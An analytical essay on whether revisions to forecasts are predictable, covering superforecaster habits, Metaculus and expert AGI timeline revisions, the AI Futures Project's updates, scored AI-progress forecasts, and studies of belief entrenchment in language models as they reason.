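Making small revisions and revising often seem to help in different ways. People who made small revisions had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Those who revised often were no better at the start but improved more over time, and they read more of the news that the site linked to. Both habits were very stable. Between the two halves of the questions, the correlation was 0.98 for frequency and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. The project's "superforecasters", the top 2% in each season, later made 5.1 forecasts per question, with an average revision of 11 points.

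The volunteers underreacted slightly by one measure, so people shouldn't necessarily make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated every volunteer's last forecast as if all of that person's revisions had been larger or smaller by a fixed percentage. Shrinking the revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% made the scores 0.3% better. About 65% of the volunteers would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

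On the movement test, people who made large revisions seemed to overreact. Their average excess movement was 0.074, compared with 0.006 for people who made small revisions, which is close to the Bayesian standard of zero. A person's forecasts can move too much by this test even when her revision was too small. Suppose she first says 80%, then 20%, and the event doesn't happen. Her movement is 0.36 + 0.04, or 0.40, far more than her initial uncertainty of 0.16. Yet a revision to 10% would have given her a better final score, because 20% corrected most of her initial error but not all of it.

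Part of the gain from larger revisions may come from the kind of questions used. About 73% of the questions depended on timing and ended with the status quo unchanged, so forecasts that had moved further towards "no" by the end usually scored better.

Small revisions are a less reliable sign of skill in forecasts of AGI dates than in the tournament. There, outcomes showed that the people who revised in small steps had started close to the truth. Without outcomes, their records would look like those of people who stayed close to a bad first forecast. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are much more common, as in professional sport or drug trials, and AI may be more like those fields than like diplomacy.

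### The AGI questions since 2020

Metaculus's two main questions on when AGI will arrive both opened in 2020. The easier one requires a single system that can convince judges it is human in a fairly undemanding Turing test. The system must also resolve ambiguous pronouns using common sense, do well on the math section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

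People usually quote the harder question, which requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. The system must also average at least 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A forecaster can therefore expect very rapid progress in language models and still give a late date because of the model car.

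The best-known jumps on the easier question are the two in April and May 2022, each of about five years. The median on the harder question has moved further:

| When | Median date on the harder question |
|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 |
| July 2022 | 2036 |
| September 2022 | 2043 |
| Early 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | 2033 |
| Late 2026 | April 2030 |

The median moved about 34 years earlier in the two years before July 2022, but only a net six years or so earlier in the four years since, with several reversals. The seven-year move in the summer of 2022 took two months. News about AI could have caused it, but so could turnover among the few dozen people whose forecasts were newest and had most of the weight.

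Each change in the table is in the opposite direction to the one before, but this is not evidence of overreaction. Writers happened to quote the forecast on these dates, often because it had just reached a high or a low, and a list of highs and lows always alternates. Even with well-chosen dates, six readings give only four pairs of neighbouring revisions, and a test needs at least 30 or so pairs to detect even heavy smoothing.

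Metaculus has far more data than this, since it records the community prediction continuously. But no published study appears to have tested revision autocorrelation on AI questions alone. The momentum test pooled all topics and left out questions about dates, so it included neither AGI question.

Researchers have instead studied the accuracy of forecasts on AI questions that have resolved. Metaculus found that the community's Brier score on 64 yes-or-no questions was 0.207, which was better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. In its simulations, a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time, so the score is compatible with good calibration. But as the urn example showed, a forecaster can be well calibrated and still ignore most of the evidence.

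Forecasts seem to be less accurate on AI questions where they move more, according to an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions summarised by Open Philanthropy (2023), a funder of AI research. This is consistent with the Good Judgment result, because the people who revise most often may be the most accurate on any given question even if the questions revised most are the hardest.

Open Philanthropy's own analysis comes closest to showing a drift that forecasters could have corrected. By June 2023, 69 of the tournament's 111 questions had resolved. Forecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors canceled out, so the forecasts showed no overall bias towards faster or slower progress.

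If those errors were already present in the early forecasts, the revisions would have drifted upward for benchmark scores and downward for computing power and papers. A regression on all the questions together could then have a constant near zero and miss both drifts. However, some of the measures had little to do with AI, such as one that tracked the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the forecasts also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they can't show whether the crowd kept underestimating benchmarks once the pace of progress was obvious.

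## Revisions in expert AI timelines

The group of forecasters behind a Metaculus median changes gradually. The largest survey of AI researchers has no fixed membership, because each round invites whoever has recently published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2022 round had 738 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778.

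Each round included questions about two milestones that sound almost the same. The first is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, the full automation of labour, is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
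|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast for tasks moved one year earlier and then 13 years earlier, which looks like momentum. In the same surveys, the forecast for occupations moved 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, which looks like overreaction. Each impression rests on a single pair of revisions. Six years separate the first two rounds, but only a little over one year separates the last two. A 2019 follow-up can't be used as an intermediate round because the researchers who ran that follow-up reworded many questions, including the definition of the main milestone, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

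### Why the surveys can't show individual revisions

The wording of a question can change these dates more than a year of developments in AI does. In every round, half of the respondents gave the probability of a milestone by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would have certain probabilities. In 2023, the first half expected a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 34 years, and the second half expected it within 17 years. This 17-year gap between random halves of one sample is larger than the widely reported 13-year revision.

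The gap between the two milestones is larger still, at about 70 years. Sarma and colleagues say this is because the full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the instructions for both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. They point out that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several about particular jobs, including one that asked respondents to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

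These effects don't explain the change between 2022 and 2023, because both rounds used the same mixture of wordings. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years. The change was also statistically significant among people who were given the second wording. Researchers probably expected the milestone sooner in late 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, than in mid-2022.

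The surveys don't show who changed their mind, or by how much. Only 17% of the people invited in 2022 took part, and 15% in 2023. Invitations in 2023 also went to authors from six conferences and journals, up from two, although respondents who had published at the original two gave much the same answers as everyone else. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected the milestone significantly sooner than people with degrees from North America, so a different mix of respondents could move the date without anyone revising a forecast.

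The published dates also depend on how the analysts combine the answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the three points that each person gave, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. For a revision test, the averaged curve is more useful than the date, since the probability of a milestone by a fixed year has the martingale property and a median date does not. Between the 2022 survey and the one a year later, the year in which the curve reached 10% moved only from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% date, calculated from the same answers, moved by 13 years.

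Forecasts for narrower tasks moved less, and not all in one direction. The 2022 and 2023 rounds shared 32 questions about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Between the two rounds, 21 of the forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year earlier. But of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer rounds and three had earlier ones. Although part of that shift comes from time passing without the tasks being achieved, it still means that researchers have not consistently moved their forecasts earlier.

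### Asking the same people twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoids the sampling problem by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panellists in summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how much AI would have affected society by 2040. They answered on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which places credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Each panellist assigned probabilities to the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

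| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The comparison covers 264 experts and superforecasters, all of whom answered both times. Their forecasts suit a revision test better than AGI dates do because the target year stays fixed and an expected level is a mean, so its expected change from one forecast to the next should be zero.

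The average change was above zero in every group, but that is weak evidence of a mistake because all 264 people lived through the same nine months of news. Repeating the test over more periods would help, but adding more people would not.

Individual answers varied much more than the averages. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of participants changed their answers a great deal. Some may have interpreted the same news differently. Others may have answered carelessly on one of the two occasions, and two answers per person are too few to correct for that noise.

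By spring 2026 the superforecasters' forecast had reached 7.89, almost the same as the experts' nine months earlier, and the gap between the two groups had halved. Superforecasters might be learning slowly from people who know the field better. If so, someone who had seen both groups' first answers could have predicted part of the revision. But the experts could just as easily have lowered their forecasts toward the superforecasters', and we can't tell from a single change in the gap whether superforecasters regularly move toward experts or did so this time by chance.

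A panellist who answers twice can revise a forecast only once. With a third answer from each panellist, researchers could check whether the people who changed their forecasts most the first time were the ones who changed them again.

### The AI Futures Project's updates

Few forecasters publish revisions as often, or explain them as fully, as the AI Futures Project. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman within about a year. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland says the scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing in 2024. By the time they published it, Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later.

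The group has since forecast several milestones. An automated coder is AI valuable enough that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep it. A superhuman AI researcher is the equivalent for research, but must meet a higher standard. Top-expert-dominating AI, which the group treats as AGI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
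|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to publication | AGI | 2027, then somewhat later | |
| During 2025 | AGI | Later | Later |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 to mid-2028 | Early 2032 to mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 1.5 years sooner | About 1.5 years sooner |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 to November 2027 | Mid-2030 to January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029, now likely in 2027 | Now likely in 2027 |

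Only the forecasts for the automated coder have two consecutive dated revisions. Kokotajlo moved his forecast about 17 months earlier, then about seven months earlier again. Lifland moved his about 20 months earlier, then about five. In both cases the second revision was in the same direction as the first and less than half its size. The smoothing formula produces this pattern when λ is between about 0.25 and 0.4, but two efficient forecasters would also produce it if the news was very good for AI in the spring and fairly good in the summer. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and share a model, so their revisions are hardly two separate cases.

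The second revisions were also small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter. Lifland gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. The middle of that range had changed by only five months.

If his dates for AGI and for an automated coder are treated as one series, Kokotajlo's forecast moved later twice and then sooner three times. Three of the four pairs of consecutive revisions therefore went in the same direction. If a coin toss decided each direction, at least three pairs would match 31% of the time. Some of the early movement is also expected, because forecasts drift later as time passes without the milestone being reached. The count also combines changes in two dates that don't measure the same thing.

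### Reasons as evidence

The group's explanations are more informative than the directions of its revisions, because they separate new information from old. An efficient forecaster revises only in response to new information, and several of the reasons that the AI Futures Project gave in April meet that standard. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models, had released a new version of its time-horizon measure. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Three new models had continued the fast trend of recent years. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one year.

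The group attributed its revisions partly to news and partly to its own further analysis of data it already had. Together, these led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Someone else could have done the same analysis earlier and predicted that part of the revision, which makes it a small example of the error that revision tests are meant to detect. A regression on six or seven dates would not have detected it.

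The August forecast may have been smoothed towards other people's views. One of the group's methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo put this at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to about 20. The method assumes that the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles at a steady rate, so growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to researchers who felt that growth was slower.

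The automated coder arrives in May 2028 if the doubling time is five months and around November 2027 if it is 3.5 months, so the longer doubling time added about half a year to the forecast. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can be rational, especially when the alternative is a survey of employees who may overrate their own tools. It becomes smoothing only if the forecaster regularly has to move back towards his original estimate.

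The November revision had a clearer trigger. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

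Events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance happen about once in 25 times, and people are more likely to write about that one than about the other 24. But this surprise concerned the central quantity in the group's model, and the group responded by looking for faults in the model as well as changing the date. The possible faults it identified were preliminary. The August forecast was inefficient if the model was wrong in a way that existing evidence could have shown, but not if AI progress sped up suddenly in the autumn.

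The group may also have moved too far. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times, and applying the same 80% share to that range gives an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.5. The group's methods also gave different dates for the superhuman AI researcher. Its full model, adjusted to match the METR estimate, gave a median of February 2027, while extrapolating researchers' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. If the group overreacted, one of its next few updates would move the date later, but ordinary disappointing news could have the same effect, and it would take a longer series of updates to distinguish the two.

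### Many named forecasters

Adding more people's public forecasts might give a longer record. The chart of named forecasters described earlier does this, using only people who gave some indication of their uncertainty. It places their forecasts at four points: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026.

The typical forecaster moved their forecast to an earlier date in 2023 and 2024, a later one in 2025, and an earlier one again in the first months of 2026. Everyone who revised in those months of 2026 chose an earlier date. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu was an exception to the trend in 2023 and 2024, and Todd was an exception in 2025. Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were among those who moved to later dates in 2025.

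Two reversals in a row are only weak evidence of overreaction, because three coin tosses alternate a quarter of the time. Counting each person separately adds little evidence, because they were following the same news. The table above already includes the revisions of two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland.

The chart also has problems that matter more for a revision test than for a general picture. It mixes some forecasts of a superhuman coder with others of AI that could do 99% of remote work, and some people changed their own definition between forecasts. A switch from a harder milestone to an easier one looks like a revision to an earlier date. The chart also groups forecasts under four dates, which hides any change that someone made and then undid in between. The compiler had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges, so the chart can't be used for the test that compares squared revisions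 with the fall in variance.

People choose when to publish a new date, and changing their mind is a good reason to do so. Someone who reviewed the evidence in March 2026 and kept their forecast may have seen no reason to announce it. So even if everyone who revised their forecast moved it earlier, it doesn't follow that every forecaster did. News coverage also favors people who have changed their minds. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported experts saying in November that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year, and a headline like that depends on someone having changed their mind.

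The directions of the revisions are enough to reject the simple complaint that AI timelines only ever get shorter. But there are too few revisions to estimate an autocorrelation, since detecting even heavy smoothing takes about 30 independent pairs. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. This argument requires the methods to be independent, but a survey respondent and a market trader who both tried ChatGPT in the same month are partly reporting the same evidence.

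### Short-range forecasts with known outcomes

Forecasts about the next year or two can be scored, and their errors provide information that forecasts of AGI dates can't yet provide. A forecast's error is the sum of the revisions it still needed to match the outcome, so if forecasters keep making errors in the same direction on separate questions, their revisions must also tend to go in one direction.

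Epoch AI, a research group, scored forecasts of AI progress to the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey. The participants were mostly early in their careers, had found the survey through a newsletter and social media, and expected advanced AI soon. Half of them thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
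| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

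Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-Bench Verified was too high. The outcome exceeded the median forecast on five of the six measures of AI progress, but on two of those the margin was trivial. Six coin tosses would give at least five heads 11% of the time, and these measures are not independent, since they tend to rise together. The survey is therefore poor evidence that forecasters generally underestimate AI progress.

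The largest miss, on revenue, was partly due to an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, because revenue grew almost fivefold. Most of the error came from this growth, which few people would have thought likely.

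The same participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. OpenAI raised its ratings for three kinds of risk, for which the median forecasts had been 60%, 30% and 65%. These median forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. The 30% forecast was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where many participants had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise.

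Todd looked at a longer period and a wider range of forecasters, and found much more consistent errors. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts somewhat less. In August 2025 Todd, who is on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, while most of the panel expected less. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, Todd predicted 23% for the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

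Both surveys asked for forecasts of FrontierMath scores. Around the start of 2025, Epoch's participants forecast 40% for the end of that year. More than six months later, with more evidence available, most of the panel expected less than 32% for the end of 2026. The two groups may have had different test conditions in mind, since scores depend on who runs a benchmark and how. But Epoch's participants had already made a better forecast, so the panel's error can't have been entirely due to unforeseeable news.

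This comparison favours the optimists because progress turned out to be fast. If it had stalled in 2025, the same 421 people would have been badly wrong and the panel would have looked more accurate. Epoch's results partly address this problem. Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later, so the participants' accuracy didn't come only from short timelines. For the same reason, a good one-year record is little help in deciding whose AGI date to believe.

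### The panel's time-horizon forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute more recently asked its panel about METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

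Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's April estimates, doubling times of four and 4.5 months, would have given between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year. Todd predicted 6 hours and considered this on track in October. The faster estimates were public when the panel answered, so this looks like another case of forecasters giving too little weight to a recent trend. However, one unusually strong model accounts for the whole jump, and no forecaster could be expected to predict its timing to within three weeks.

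On a related question, the median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach 8 hours by 2030. This answer is odder, because going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about the same number of doublings as going from 1.5 to 3.4. Yet the experts seemed to expect the earlier step to take eight months and the later one three years or more. The superforecasters' median was 2028, which implies a milder slowdown.

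Some of this may come from using medians, since the two figures can come from different people. It may also arise because a question about dates allows for the possibility that progress stops or that METR runs out of tasks long enough to measure. But if the experts believed their forecast for the end of 2026 and had no reason to expect a slowdown in 2027, they should already have given an earlier date for reaching 8 hours. Here an observer could predict the direction of the next revision from the panel's own numbers, without waiting for a long series of revisions.

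### Errors in both directions

Mathematics produced the most extreme underestimate. In the 2023 researcher survey, respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in which the median date for solving such a problem, for example a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In October 2026, Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem the month before, though formal validation could take several years, and that it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The hundreds of solutions all followed from one unexpected improvement in mathematical ability, so they shouldn't be counted as hundreds of separate forecasting errors.

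Other forecasters expected too much. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Progress was also slower than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project estimated in April that it was about 65% as fast, and Lifland and colleagues raised this estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Its leading company had annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

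The benchmark errors are the hardest to excuse because forecasters had made them before. Participants in the forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2023 also underestimated benchmark scores, and anyone on the panel could have known that by the summer of 2025. A second run of errors in the same direction, on new benchmarks and after a published warning, is better evidence of inefficiency than any of the revisions to AGI dates. However, there have been only two such runs, and participants in Epoch's survey, which took place between them, mostly avoided the mistake. Todd also seems to have avoided it eventually, reporting more accurate forecasts from the end of 2025 onwards.

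## Language models that revise while reasoning, without new evidence

Experts revise their timelines too rarely to test, and news always arrives between one forecast and the next. With a language model, a researcher can avoid both problems by asking thousands of questions and recording the model's belief before and after it reasons, with no new information in between. If the belief moves predictably, unexpected news can't be the reason. But the researcher first has to decide what counts as the model's belief.

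### Reading a belief from a model

The simplest method is to ask for a number. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which tells the model to give the probability that its guess is correct and nothing else. Another method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researcher asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false, and calculates

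belief = P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

If the model gives "True" a probability of 60% and "False" 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the belief is 75%.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares the two on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option exam on which the models got 16% to 29% of the questions right. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy and 25 to 60 points above their token probabilities. Stated confidence also reflects more than token probability plus noise. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) identifies internal activity that explains 38% of the variation in stated confidence beyond what token probabilities explain.

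If a method overstates a model's confidence by the same amount before and after a revision, the error cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other. Changing the method between readings can distort the measured revision. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability of the same answers was 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change also reversed whether stated numbers or token probabilities looked better calibrated. A researcher who used one prompt for the prior and another for the posterior could therefore record a large revision when the model's view of the question had not changed.

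A second model can also read the reasoning and judge from it how likely each answer is. This works even when the first model's probabilities are hidden, and the second model reads roughly what a user would see. But the first model may be ready to give an answer before its text reveals it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) stopped two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, partway through their reasoning. They forced the models to answer immediately, applied a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity), and had another model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the forced answers and probes usually matched the final answer from the start, long before the reader could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. On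 easy questions, then, the second model may report gradually rising confidence even though the first would have given the same answer all along.

Probes can also mislead, because one that seems to detect a model's belief may only be detecting its next word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained probes on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as it solved artificial reasoning problems. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, barely above chance. The problem isn't universal, since they found that the final answer was easier to detect than the next candidate with a different model, task and type of probe.

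### Should thinking leave beliefs unchanged on average?

The martingale property is usually derived for a forecaster who instantly sees everything that follows from what she knows, so she never revises a forecast just by thinking. Real reasoners do revise this way. For example, someone asked whether the thousandth decimal digit of pi is a 7 should say 10% before working it out and 0% or 100% afterward. They have no new evidence about the world, but the expected change in their forecast is still zero, because a 10% chance of rising 90 points balances a 90% chance of falling 10.

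*Logical Induction* (2016) proves a general version of this for an idealised reasoner that has limited computing time and improves its probabilities for mathematical statements as it thinks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, explain the idea as a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. The reasoner counts as a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits from it. One consequence is a theorem called No Expected Net Update:

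Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)]

The left side is the reasoner's probability on day n for the nth statement in a sequence, and the right side is the probability it expects to give that statement on a later day, f(n). The two sides converge as n grows. If they didn't, a trader could keep buying shares whose prices were going to rise.

The theorem applies only in the long run. A logical inductor would still qualify as one even if someone ruined its beliefs for a whole day. A few predictable revisions therefore don't violate the standard, but a simple pattern that persists indefinitely does, and "beliefs move further from 50%" is such a simple pattern. The pattern is more excusable in a language model, which usually starts each question afresh and can't learn from its past revisions unless its developers train it to. The people who run the model can still notice the pattern and correct for it.

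### The Martingale Score experiments

He and colleagues looked for this pattern in six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. They used questions from three domains. Forecasting questions came from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. Opinion questions came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post a view and invite others to argue against it. For paper review, the model saw the abstract and reviews of a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and had to decide whether to accept it.

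The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated, with two copies of a model arguing opposite sides. They did so with no special instructions, with a "critical thinking" prompt to consider that they might be wrong, and with a "prior-conforming" prompt to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then acted as judge and gave a probability after each step.

The Martingale Score, the slope of belief updates on prior beliefs, was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought setups, and significantly so in 48. The published averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for opinion questions and 0.086 for paper review. Averaging the individual scores over the six models shows how much the prompts and methods mattered:

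| Domain | No prompt | Critical thinking | Prior-conforming | Debate, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | +0.031 | +0.018 | +0.062 | −0.010 |
| Opinion questions | +0.100 | +0.095 | +0.112 | +0.072 |
| Paper review | +0.086 | +0.087 | −0.002 | +0.143 |

The first three columns of numbers are for chain of thought. In forecasting, the prompts worked as intended, which suggests that the score measures something real. In paper review, the prompt designed to entrench the models produced all three negative chain-of-thought scores. The published average of 0.086 for that domain seems to have been calculated without minus signs, since the average with them is 0.057.

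These scores are per reasoning step, so small values can add up. Suppose each step tends to increase a belief's distance from 50% by a proportion equal to the score. A belief that starts at 60% would then reach about 64% after ten steps with a score of 0.037, and about 77% with a score of 0.103.

None of the 18 forecasting debate scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative. But the debate estimates were much less precise than those for chain of thought. DeepSeek V3's score of −0.093 in one debate setup was not significant, while DeepSeek R1's +0.012 with chain of thought was. Debate may have left some entrenchment that the test couldn't detect. It clearly didn't remove entrenchment from paper review, where all 18 debate scores were positive and 11 were significant. He and colleagues conclude from a regression across all the domains that debate reduces entrenchment, but the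 table supports this only for forecasting and opinion questions. A debate turn may also contain much more argument than one reasoning step.

All six models are now old. DeepSeek R1 was the only one trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, as most leading models now are, and it was significantly less entrenched than the rest. *DERELAB* (2026), which tests how models update on new statements, likewise found less confirmation bias in Qwen3-32B when the model used extended thinking. The R1 result gives some reason to expect lower entrenchment scores from today's models, though one model from early 2025 can't show how they behave.

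### What the judge measured

GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with those of the other judges. They correlated at 0.75 to 0.78 with the ratings of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems. Random errors in the ratings would have lowered the scores.

A bigger problem is that the judge, GPT-4o, was instructed to give its own belief as an independent observer, not to estimate the belief of the model that wrote the text. The starting belief was GPT-4o's opinion before it read any of the reasoning. The ratings therefore track how much an argument would change a reader's belief, which matters to users but isn't the same as how much the model changed its own.

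The judge also received all the steps at once. The instructions told it to base each rating only on the text up to that point, but the conclusion was already in front of it. If some of the later text influenced the earlier ratings, even a perfectly rational model would seem entrenched, because a rating that already contains part of the next move will help to predict that move. Let k be the share of the next move that leaks into the current rating, V the variance of true beliefs and D the variance of true changes from one step to the next. The score for a rational model is then

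k(1 − k)D / (V + k²D)

If beliefs have a standard deviation of 20 points, changes have one of 10 points, and the judge mistakenly includes a fifth of each change in the rating before it, the score is 0.04, about the average for forecasting. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out this error, since the human raters did the same task and could have made the same mistake. Researchers could prevent it by showing the judge one more step at a time and recording its rating before showing the next step.

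### Hedged openings

A positive score could also mean that the model's first belief was too cautious. Suppose a model first assigns a probability of 40% to some claims and 60% to others, then moves to 38% and 62% after reasoning. These revisions are predictable, and the score is 0.2, regardless of how many of the claims are true. If 38% of the first group and 62% of the second are true, the reasoning has corrected the model's excessive caution. If the true figures are 45% and 55%, the model was already overconfident and the reasoning has made it more so.

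The forecasting outcomes don't show which of these happened. He et al. report that beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth on average, which seems to support the more charitable interpretation, but their measure, the distance between the probability and the outcome, rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% will be 0.42 away from the outcome on average. Raising the forecast to 100% cuts the average distance to 0.30, even though it worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

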